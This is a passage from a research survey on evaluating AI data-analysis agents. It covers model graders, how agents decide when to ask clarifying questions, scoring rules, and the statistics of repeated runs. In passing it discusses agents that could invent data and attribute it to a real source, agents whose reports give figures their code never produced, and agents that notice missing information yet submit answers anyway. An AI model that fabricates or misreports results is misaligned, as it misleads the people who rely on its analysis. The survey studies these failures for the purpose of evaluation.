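| Kimi K2.5 | 49% | 3.70 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38% | 3.39 | 3.11 |

A different model ranks first in each column. Gemini's accuracy also varied by type of task, from 77% on fetching and analysing market data to 44% on interpreting documents. Models that had a low reasoning setting ran on it to save money, so their scores probably understate what they could do. Without the specialist tools, accuracy on 30 of the more difficult tasks fell from 54% to 33% for Claude and from 48% to 25% for GPT-5.2.

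Akinpelu and colleagues conclude that the models plan better than they execute, partly because even the lowest approach score, 3.39 out of 5, is 68% of the maximum. But the scale starts at 1, so 3.39 is only 60% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Measured this way, Gemini's approach score falls from 75% to 69%, and the gap between it and Gemini's 62% accuracy shrinks from 13 points to 7.

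The source score does not fully test whether an answer is grounded in the data. Under the published instructions, the grader receives the question, the expert's suggested steps and the agent's answer, but no tool results, and it should accept any source that is plausible and available to the agent. An agent could therefore invent a price, attribute it to the right database and get full marks for sources. The approach grader does receive the agent's steps, so it might detect that the agent never queried the database.

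The source score also depends heavily on whether the question names a source. Akinpelu and colleagues compared 61 questions that named a source with versions that didn't. Gemini's source score was 3.88 with the source named and 1.84 without, while its accuracy was almost the same (69% and 71%). Gemini apparently found the right data about as often either way, but seldom mentioned the source unless the question named it. Leaving out the source is a fault in a report that someone else has to check, but a much smaller one than making up the data.

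### Grading reasoning, code and report together

*DSAEval* (2026) combines its scores into one total. Its 641 problems are based on 285 datasets, mostly from Kaggle notebooks and textbooks. The agent submits its code and a written report, and model graders score the reasoning, the code and the final result from 0 to 10. The total is 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among 11 models with 8.16, followed by GPT-5.2 with 7.71 and MiMo-V2-Flash with 7.64.

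The graders also mark as true or false whether the report matches the code's output. This mark isn't part of the formula, so an agent that reports figures its code never produced loses points only if the graders also lower another score.

Three published examples show how unevenly a model can apply such a scale. In the first, an agent had to count the images in a dataset. Its figures matched the reference exactly, and the grader gave it a 9. Under the grader's instructions, a result as good as the reference should get a 5 or 6, and only a significantly better one should get a 9 or 10.

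In the second case, an agent had to measure the tone of 732 social-media posts. It found that 63.7% were positive, compared with 47.8% in the reference answer. The agent had analysed the original posts, while the reference seems to come from a cleaned version, and the request could mean either. The grader gave scores of 8, 8 and 7, for a total of 7.6, and praised the agent's eight-panel dashboard. Accepting another reading of the request is reasonable, but the grader seems to have given credit for presentation beyond what was requested, which was only a chart of the overall distribution.

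The third example is a forecast of wind power. The agent reported an average error of 77%, against 2.6% in the reference answer. The grader concluded that the code had not produced the agent's figures, but wrote in the same explanation that it had. It seems to have mistaken the real mismatch between the report and the reference answer for one between the report and the code. The task is also faulty. The agent is supposed to train a model on the first 5,000 observations and test it on the next 15, but the instructions give the positions of those 15 as 1,000 to 1,014, which are inside the training data. A program that compared the reported figures with the code's output would have avoided the grader's mistake, and a person who read the task would probably have noticed the faulty positions.

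### How far can evaluators trust model graders?

DAComp has the most detailed comparison with people. Experts graded 300 reports on more than 7,000 rubric items, and Lei and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. DAComp uses a version that also counts large disagreements more than small ones.

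| What they graded | Experts with one another | Gemini 2.5 Flash with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Readability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Analytical depth | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Visualisation | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The model agreed with the experts almost as much as they agreed with each other. They agreed little on readability, so a better grader wouldn't help much there unless the experts first agreed on what makes a report readable.

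As in ConDABench, the choice of grader still affects the scores. GPT-5 scored between 54 and 72 for the same work, depending on which of five models graded it. The ranking of the seven agents was far more stable. Three of the four alternative graders ranked them in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fourth swapped second and third place. Rankings are more likely to be stable when scores are far apart, though, and GPT-5 led this group by almost 17 points.

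In *π-BENCH*, three experts reviewed the grader's verdicts on 120 runs and disagreed with 2.7% of its checklist decisions. This rate may be low partly because the criteria are specific and the grader saw selected evidence. ConDABench's grader, which judged whole answers, matched people in 88% of cases. But small error rates add up, as in HiL-Bench. With about seven checklist items per task and independent errors, experts would accept every verdict in only about 83% of runs. This matters most when items are mandatory, because one wrong verdict can then fail a good answer.

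Akinpelu and colleagues compared their graders only with one another. Among the 139 questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best or joint-best accuracy, all three graders gave the same score in 50% of cases and two of the three did in another 37%. Graders can agree and all be wrong, so these figures don't replace a comparison with people. *DSAEval* states that its graders' scores align closely with human evaluation, but offers only "empirical observations" as support. It rejected one candidate grader, Doubao-Seed-1.8, for giving almost every agent a high score. The paper names the second grader as GPT-5.1 in one place and GPT-5.2 in another, so GPT-5.2 may have graded its own work.

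High agreement can be especially misleading for grounding, because most claims in a typical report are probably supported. Suppose people find that 50 of 1,000 claims have no support. A grader that approves every claim agrees with them 95% of the time, but it catches none of the 50 and its kappa is 0. Evaluators should report the grader's precision and recall for unsupported claims, which the agreement figures above don't measure.

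Model graders are also known to favour long answers when they compare chatbots. The effect of length on data-analysis reports is less clear, and it may sometimes lower their scores. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), by a team that runs a business-analysis agent, scored the agent's answers item by item. A model's overall scores had put the agent's "deep reports" last, but the item scores did not support this, and the team concluded that overall scores mix up form and content. The team also declined to rank the agent's modes by the item scores, most of which came from shortened text. A grader that sees only the first half of a report may mark everything in the second half as missing.

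An evaluator can test for length bias by adding a few true but irrelevant paragraphs to answers that the grader has already scored. The completeness score should stay the same. If it rises, the grader is rewarding length.

### Programs, rubrics and experts

Exact matching works best when the answer is a single value, a date or a short list. A program grades the same answer the same way every time, costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by how polished the presentation is. When the whole question has a closed answer, as in DAEval, exact matching may be enough to grade the result.

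Rubrics suit reports in which several methods or wordings are acceptable. They work better when each item covers one observable thing. "Does the answer state that one month's data are missing?" is a better item than "Is the answer transparent about data quality?" because two graders are more likely to agree on it. Evaluators can also use different graders for different parts of one answer. For the sales report, a program would check the 10% and both totals, and a model would check whether the agent mentioned the missing month.

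Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every run, but they are needed to decide which elements an answer must include and which methods are valid. They are also the better choice for grading claims about causes, such as whether new customers explain a rise in sales, and reports where a mistake could have serious consequences. When a model does the routine grading, experts should regularly check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include cases where several model graders disagreed and some where they all agreed, since models may make the same mistakes.

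## Do current agents ask when they should?

In April 2026, leading agents mostly did not ask when they should. Elfeki and colleagues tested four leading models on HiL-Bench, where every task has gaps that only a person can fill. When given all the missing information at the start, the models passed 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best model passed 39.3%. By early December, the top four models on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored between 74 and 80. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but agents clearly improved a great deal. It is less clear whether they got better at judging when a question is needed or just ask more readily.

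### HiL-Bench in April

In the April test, a model passed a task if at least one of three runs gave the correct result. Ask-F1 combines recall, the share of blockers resolved, and precision, the share of questions that were relevant.

| Model | SQL: all information given | SQL: had to ask | SQL: recall | SQL: precision | Coding: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61% | 54% | 9.4% |
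| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59% | 36% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 23% | 54% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14% | 55% | 2.0% |

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and found a different main weakness in each developer's models.

The two GPT models usually didn't detect the gap. In SQL tasks, 93% of GPT-5.4's tool-use mistakes were wrong values passed to the right tool, like the sales agent querying the calendar year. Access to the ask tool hardly changed this, because a model has to detect a gap before it can ask about it.

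Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was missing and submitted an answer anyway. In runs without the ask tool, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck in 45% of the SQL failures classed as "alignment". The share was still about 40% in runs with the tool.

Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost as many SQL blockers as Claude, but its questions were broad, and only about a third were relevant.

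Elfeki and colleagues describe these patterns as stable properties of each model family, but question precision doesn't fit that description well. On the coding tasks, Gemini's precision rose to 48% and Claude's fell to 26%. All four models have since been replaced, so the patterns are best read as findings about the models of early 2026.

### What the December leaderboard measures

The top score on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, published under the name Scale Labs, is 79.67%, but the explanatory text still names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. The text describes two metrics, Ask-F1 and the pass rate, while the leaderboard gives one score per model. That score is almost certainly the pass rate for SQL and coding together. GPT-5.4's leaderboard score is 9.67, close to the 9.3% of all tasks it passed in April and far below its Ask-F1 that month, which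 was 32% on SQL and 36% on coding. The top score also corresponds to a whole number of tasks, 239 of 300.

The April counterpart of the December scores is therefore 24%, not 39.3%. But the leaderboard's figures for some older models differ from the paper's:

| Model | April paper, all tasks | December leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.3% | 35.3% |
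| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7% |

The scores of the same Gemini and Claude models rose by about 15 points, while those of the GPT models hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference, but it may have retested some models after changing the tasks, instructions or harness. The safest comparison is within the leaderboard, where the best of the April models scores 38.3% and the best current model scores 79.7%. Even this assumes that Scale Labs tested both on the same version. The margins of error for the top four models are four to five points each, so Muse Wonder's lead over Fable 5.2 may be due to chance.

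Some of the rise probably comes from better problem-solving. Opus 4.6 passed about 80% of the tasks in April when it was given all the information. If a newer model could solve every task with full information but was no better at resolving blockers, its score should rise roughly in proportion, from 38% to 48%. Most of the 41-point gain must have another cause, most likely better asking. Newer models may also be better at guessing the missing information. Elfeki and colleagues checked that the tasks couldn't be passed without asking, but they used models from early 2026 for that check.

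Solving tasks and asking clarifying questions are still separate abilities. Claude Opus 5 passes 57% of tasks on HiL-Bench but 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's coding tasks. Scale Labs runs both leaderboards.

A score of 80% can also overstate how often the agent is right on a single run, which is all a manager gets when she sends her request once. The April pass rate counts the best of three runs, and the leaderboard appears to do the same. If every run had the same chance of success on every task, a 42% chance would be enough to score 80%, since 1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.80.

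### The same model in a different harness

The leaderboard runs nearly all models in a harness called SWE-agent, which tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out. Other harnesses encourage questions less. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in products that programmers use every day. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, passed 7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. Both products have their own tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it, in some cases because the harness discourages questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation.

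Trinh and colleagues then added instructions on when and how to ask, and a second ask tool modelled on the one in HiL-Bench. The pass rate rose to 53% for Codex but only 15% for Claude Code.

| Model | Leaderboard, in SWE-agent | Developer's own harness | Own harness, changed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | 7% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7% | 3% | 15% |

The first column may cover a different set of tasks from the other two. The added instructions refer to codebases, so Trinh and colleagues may have used only the coding tasks, which are harder. Still, the two models are 2 points apart in SWE-agent and 38 points apart in their developers' harnesses with the changed instructions. A company that uses Opus 4.7 in Claude Code would learn little from the model's leaderboard score. There was a similar effect in AM-BENCH, the test in which nobody replies, where one harness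 produced more than twice as many questions as the others.

The two agents also responded to different instructions. Codex improved most when the instructions stressed that it would fail the task if it did not ask, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code, whose pass rate reached 12%. Claude Code did better with a change to another instruction, which had let the agent skip a question if it could settle the matter from the codebase. When Trinh and colleagues stopped it from relying even on answers that the codebase implied, its pass rate rose by 22% in relative terms. This change made no difference to Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could.

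Trinh and colleagues tried these variations on HiL-Bench itself, so the best results may be somewhat inflated. No agent came close to the pass rate it achieved when given full information, and all of them still left many blockers unresolved.

### Questions that agents plan but never ask

Database agents in late 2026 still tended to notice a gap and go ahead anyway, as Claude had in April. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to explore a database, list its clarifying questions in order of importance, ask them and then write the query. On the lighter tasks from BIRD-INTERACT, it planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often went straight to the query and never returned to the remaining questions, although it had not decided they were irrelevant.

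Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the list of questions outside the conversation. The agent can ask a question, delete it or add a new one, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty. If the sales agent had listed the year and the treatment of returns, and the manager answered only the first, the agent would still have to ask about returns or delete that question.

Li, Gong and colleagues tested PlanPool on tasks that Opus 4.8 could solve when it had every clarification. These were 171 lighter tasks and 225 of the 600 tasks in the full set.

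| Tasks | Method | Correct | Correct, and asked about every ambiguity | Wrong, and missed an ambiguity | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| Lighter | Plan in the conversation | 79.5% | 42.1% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| Lighter | PlanPool | 81.3% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| Full | Agent decides freely | 67.1% | 31.6% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
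| Full | Plan in the conversation | 69.8% | 45.8% | 11.1% | 2.9 |
| Full | PlanPool | 67.1% | 48.0% | 8.4% | 3.6 |

PlanPool made the agent more thorough, but not reliably more accurate. On the full set, the agent with PlanPool was correct exactly as often as the agent that decided freely. One possible reason is that some of the annotated ambiguities don't change the result, so asking about them doesn't improve accuracy.

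Li, Gong and colleagues also tried giving the agent all the information about the database at the start. On the lighter tasks, it then asked fewer questions (2.0) and was correct less often (69.6%) than when it explored the database itself. Similarly, in *iPrefBench*, the test of agents that operate mobile phones, Qwen3.8-27B asked about 34% of the details that only the user knew when it had no history of the user's activity, but 21% when it had the full history. More context helps an agent fill in the details that the context covers, but apparently doesn't help it recognise which details are still missing.

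### Searching or guessing instead of asking

An agent that is unsure can also keep looking. Tao and colleagues studied this with DiscoBench, their test of agents that search the web. They compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous points in the tasks:

| What the agent did | Got past the ambiguous point |
|---|---|
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
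| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several possible answers, and that its mistake is failing to ask which one the user meant. The sales agent would make the same mistake if it kept reading column descriptions to find out which year the manager meant. The 4.6-point difference between the two kinds of guessing doesn't prove that searching does harm, because agents may search longer when the problem is harder. Asking has a much larger advantage, but partly because the test's simulated user supplies a clue that distinguishes the possible answers.

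Reminding ten models that requests may be ambiguous raised their average share of correct final answers from 28.6% to 33.7%. The models also chose correctly whether to ask at 69% of the points they reached, up from 59%. Nothing was ambiguous at some of these points, and asking there counted as a mistake, so the reminder did more than make the models ask everywhere. It didn't help every model, and Claude Opus 4.7's final accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

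Agents noticed some gaps more easily than others. Many asked when a request contained a false statement, which the search results often contradicted. They more often missed cases where several people or things fitted the description, or where the request gave no criterion for a ranking. In *iPrefBench*, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual choice was unavailable. When nothing blocked the task, they tended to accept whatever value was present. One agent, for example, booked a trip for the dates the app had already filled in. Qwen3.8-27B often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, and then guessed.

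This suggests that an agent would be more likely to ask the sales manager about a missing returns table than about which year "last year" means. A missing table stops the work, but the database has believable figures for either year.

iPrefBench also shows how little agents ask by default. It has 130 tasks, and about 41% of them need no question at all. On average, a task has 0.89 details that only the user knows, but the seven agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right in only 48% of the tasks.

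When the test added a separate clarification phase before the task, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details that only the user knew, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%.

### Training agents to ask

Instructions can make an agent ask more questions, but training might teach it which ones are worth asking. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a numerical reward. Each question that targeted a blocker added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of each attempt, the reward also increased by the share of blockers the model had found, so finding three of four added 0.75.

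They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, coding | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Pass rate, SQL | 11% | – | 24% |
| Pass rate, coding | 1% | – | 7% |

With only 30 test tasks, a 13-point gain in the pass rate is about four tasks. The gains in Ask-F1 are more convincing, and they partly carried over between SQL and coding in both directions. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve on its own. But both kinds of task have the same ask tool, the same judge and usually three to five blockers each, so a model that had only learned to expect several gaps in every task might also improve on both.

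The reward also favours asking questions that will probably be useless. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a question that doesn't loses 0.1. If p is the chance that a question finds a new blocker, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. This works when every task has blockers, but the training included no requests that could be completed without a question.

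*CLEAT*, a training method from October 2026, rewards questions for their effect instead. From the same point in a conversation, the model continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result otherwise

Suppose the sales agent gets the right answer in nine of ten runs when it asks about the year, and in five of ten when it doesn't. The value of the question is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A question about the chart's colour leaves the success rate at five in ten, so its value is zero. If the agent later learns to find the company's definition of "last year" in a glossary, the question about the year also loses its value.

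A second, smaller model learns to predict these values. If the highest predicted value is above zero, the agent must ask the corresponding question. Otherwise the agent continues on its own and may still choose to ask something. Because the values change as the agent learns, CLEAT keeps updating the predictions during training. Stopping the updates early lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings tested.

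With Qwen3 4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel tasks, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Other gains were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support. It also led in two settings it had not been trained on, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond its training settings. None of the tests involved data analysis, and all the users were simulated.

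### Better judgement or a familiar test?

Some of the gains on HiL-Bench may well come from adaptation to the test, because every task contains blockers, the instructions tell agents to ask when stuck, and the ranked score ignores needless questions. HiL-Dynamics shows how much pressure to ask can raise a score, since changes to the instructions and tools raised Codex's pass rate by 46 points without any training. Warning an agent that it will fail unless it asks is accurate for every HiL-Bench task, but it would be poor advice when a request is already clear.

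Developers could also train on the 200 public tasks or similar ones, although there is no direct evidence that any have. Scale Labs keeps another 100 tasks private. It also says it features a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts, but the HiL-Bench ranking includes seven Claude models, so the rule evidently doesn't exclude a company whose earlier models took the test. Separate scores for the public and private tasks would help show whether familiarity with the tasks affects results.

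Results from other tests suggest that the better scores don't yet reflect good general judgement. GPT-6.1 Sol passes 62% of HiL-Bench, but in Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark, it was only somewhat more likely to uncover relevant facts than their irrelevant "twins". Claude Opus 5 passes 57% of HiL-Bench, but in iPrefBench it asked about fewer than half of the details that only the user knew. Neither Ask2Decide nor iPrefBench included Muse Wonder or Claude Fable 5.2, so the current leaders may do better.

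The improvement probably reflects better judgement about when to ask, as well as a habit of asking more. The reminder in DiscoBench made agents better at telling ambiguous points from clear ones, and CLEAT's training improved decisions on a test that mixes vague and clear instructions. These results show that models can be trained or prompted to be selective, but not that selectivity raised the HiL-Bench scores. A high HiL-Bench score is good evidence that an agent will ask the sales manager which year she means, if its harness encourages questions. It is only weak evidence that the agent will avoid unnecessary questions, such as what colour the chart should be.

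## How are the separate grades combined into a result?

A company choosing between two agents usually wants one number, but the same five grades can produce very different numbers depending on how they are combined. Anthropic's guide lists three kinds of rule. Evaluators can compare a weighted average of the grades with a threshold, pass a run only if it passes every check, or mix the two. For example, they can use an average that drops to 0 if the run fails a mandatory check.

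The table applies the rules to three runs of the sales agent. The five checks have equal weight, and the data and final-answer checks are mandatory.

| Run | Average | Every check must pass | Average with mandatory checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all five checks | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| Makes a needless web search | 80% | Fail | 80% |
| Doesn't mention the missing month | 80% | Fail | 0% |

Only the third rule distinguishes the harmless web search from the missing month, which could greatly change the manager's result.

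Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Some benchmarks are stricter. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent makes every expected tool call with every expected parameter and gets exactly the expected outputs. τ-bench multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1, for the final state of the database and the information given to the customer, so a 0 on either fails the run.

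*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages most of its measures but keeps safety out of the average. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. For the same reason, an agent that can change a database should have to pass a "deleted no records" check. The list of mandatory checks should stay short, though, because a long one is almost as strict as requiring every check to pass.

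### Checks that fail together

Suppose an agent passes each of five checks in 90% of runs. Its average score is 90%, but if the checks are independent, it passes all five in only about 59% of runs (0.9⁵).

Real checks are not independent. A sales agent that assumes the calendar year instead of asking fails the check on clarifying questions and also fetches the wrong data. An agent that fails each of five checks in ten of 100 runs passes everything in 90 runs if all the failures are in the same ten runs, but in only 50 if each check fails in a different ten. The average pass rate is 90% in both cases, so a report should also give the share of runs that pass every mandatory check and the stage at which the others fail.

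Bryan Bischof, head of AI at the investment firm Theory Ventures, describes a failure funnel in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science*, a write-up of a podcast interview. The evaluator runs a series of yes-or-no checks in causal order and records where each test case first fails. Suppose 20 of 100 sales requests fail at the clarifying question, 12 at the data, 3 at the calculation and 5 at the final answer, and 60 pass. The developers then fix the agent's clarifying questions, but 15 of those 20 requests now fail at the data stage. The pass rate rises only from 60% to 65%, which looks disappointing unless the report also shows that the agent now asks properly. To show such changes, Bischof recommends a transition matrix, a table of how many cases moved from each stage to each other stage.

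A funnel records only the first failure, so the order of the checks affects which failures are counted. GeoNatureAgent checked for missing tools first, and "tool missing" was the most common failure it recorded.

### Tracing errors to their origin

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) represents a run as a dependency graph instead of a fixed sequence. Each step is a point, with arrows leading to it from the steps whose results it uses. In the sales example, arrows would run from the two `describe_table` calls to the query, and from the query to the calculation. GPT-4o scores every step from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each of five types of step: planning, choosing a tool, setting parameters, running the tool and writing the answer.

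A step fails if its score is below a threshold, which is 3 for most step types. The program then checks the steps that fed into the failed step. If any of them also failed, the program labels the new failure as propagated and links it to the lowest-scoring one. Otherwise, it labels the step as a root cause.

Suppose the sales agent describes the tables correctly (5), chooses the wrong year (1), and then scores 2 each for the query, the calculation and the answer. Scoring the steps separately would give four failures. AgentEval reports one root cause, the choice of year, and three consequences. It also grades most steps by the input they received, so a calculation that correctly handles the wrong year's data may not fail.

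Across 450 test cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, Guo and colleagues found 847 failed steps, of which 535 (63%) were propagated. Counting every failed step as a separate mistake would have made the total number of mistakes 2.7 times as high.

The overall score does not remove this repetition, however. It is a weighted harmonic mean,

Q = Σwᵢ / Σ(wᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the score of step i and wᵢ is one plus the number of later steps that depend on it. For the five sales steps, in a single chain, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Q is 15/8 = 1.9. If the last three steps each scored 5 for handling their input correctly, Q would be 2.4. The propagated failures therefore still lower the score. An evaluator who wants to penalise the wrong year only once should count root causes, or grade each step as if the earlier ones had been right.

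To validate the method, experts graded 987 steps in 150 runs and marked 195 as failures.

| Method | Failed steps found | Root causes identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only the final output | 41% | – |
| Grade each step separately | 67% | 38% |
| AgentEval | 89% | 72% |

On data analysis, AgentEval found 88% of the failures and 78% of the root causes. The experts agreed with each other on root causes in 81% of cases overall. The first row is low partly because a grader that sees only the last step can't find an early mistake that leaves no trace there. Guo and colleagues also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs, and later steps improved in 26 of them.

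The method works less well on unfamiliar tasks. It identified 55–61% of root causes on τ-bench and 52% on a coding benchmark. It also needs a record of which step used which result, and it loses most of its advantage when more than about 60% of runs contain loops or parallel branches that don't fit the graph.

During a four-month trial, developers found that 31% of their data-analysis agent's execution failures were database queries that ran without an error but selected the wrong rows. After they added examples to the agent's instructions, its parameter error rate fell from 27% to 11%.

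### At least one success, or success every time

An agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report one of two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

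where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose the sales agent succeeds in six of eight runs. Any three runs must include a success, because only two failed, so pass@3 is 1. There are 56 ways to choose three runs, and in 20 of them all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.75³ = 0.42, and this method tends to overestimate consistency when there are few runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, so the two calculations give similar results.

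pass^k suits a manager who relies on every answer, such as one who gets a sales report each month. pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on several attempts and keep the one that works. The manager has no such test. If three runs tell her +10%, +10% and −4.4%, she can't be sure which is right, even though pass@3 counts this as a success. The same problem affected a data-science contest that Bischof organised for 150 people working with agents. Wrong answers cost nothing and participants could submit as often as they liked, so the most successful ones made many attempts instead of checking each answer. Even so, the median score was 23 out of 65.

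The two measures also show whether failures are predictable. One agent might always solve the same half of the tasks, while another solves every task half the time. Both succeed in 50% of runs, but pass^3 is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of runs. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

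### How steady are exploratory analyses?

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on repeated runs for open-ended analysis. It simulates a supply chain in which some producers deliver poor goods. No column records quality, so the agent has to trace falling sales back through stores and a wholesaler to the producer and product responsible. The score is the number of producer-product pairs the agent correctly names, divided by the number of pairs in its list and the true list combined, counting each pair once. An agent that names five pairs, three of which are among the four true ones, scores 3/6 = 0.5.

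Łabędzki and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort on four versions of the task, with five runs of each. They measured instability with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and combined it with the mean score:

Business utility = mean × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
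|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Gemini overtakes GPT-5.2 because its scores vary less. This ranking depends on the formula, whose constants come from psychological research on how people value gains and losses of money. Simply multiplying the averages in the table by 1 − CV puts GPT-5.2 ahead, 0.41 to 0.37.

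The formula also favours consistent agents, even when their scores are mediocre. An agent that scores 0.6 in all five runs has a utility of 0.6. One that scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the same mean but a utility of only 0.09, although a company that could check the answers might prefer the second agent. Publishing the mean and the CV separately lets readers decide how much consistency matters to them.

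A less ambiguous request hardly changed the average score (0.39, compared with 0.41 for the original), but a weaker signal in the data lowered it to 0.23. The study covers only one business problem, and newer models have replaced those it tested. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness in general assistance and customer service, where reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models.

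### When is a lead more than chance?

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 300 tasks, the 95% interval is about 5.5 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 300) = 0.055

The agent's true success rate on such tasks could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 54.5% to 65.5%. An agent ranked a few places higher with 63% may be no better.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue. The Data Agent Benchmark, for example, has about six queries per dataset, and an agent that misreads one dataset may fail several of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for tasks that are clustered in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If that were true of the example, its true margin would be 9 to 14 points.

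Running the same tasks again reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between the agent's runs, which can be large. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to choose the most likely next word every time did not remove the variation. But five runs of the same 300 tasks still cover only those 300, so more runs can't show how the agent would do on different tasks.

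Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the noise, because a hard task is hard for both. Suppose agent A passes 180 of 300 tasks and agent B passes 192, a lead of 4 points. If each agent had its own set of 300 tasks, the confidence interval for the lead would be −4 to +12 points, so A might be better. If they had the same tasks, and B passed 18 that A failed while A passed 6 that B failed, the interval would shrink to between 1 and 7 points, and B is probably better. Using the same tasks reduces the noise only a little if the agents succeed on very different ones.

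When both agents have run each task several times, an evaluator can calculate the interval for one agent's lead over the other by resampling, as *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes. The evaluator randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, allowing repeats, and calculates the lead from all of both agents' runs on the drawn tasks. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the calculated leads form the interval.

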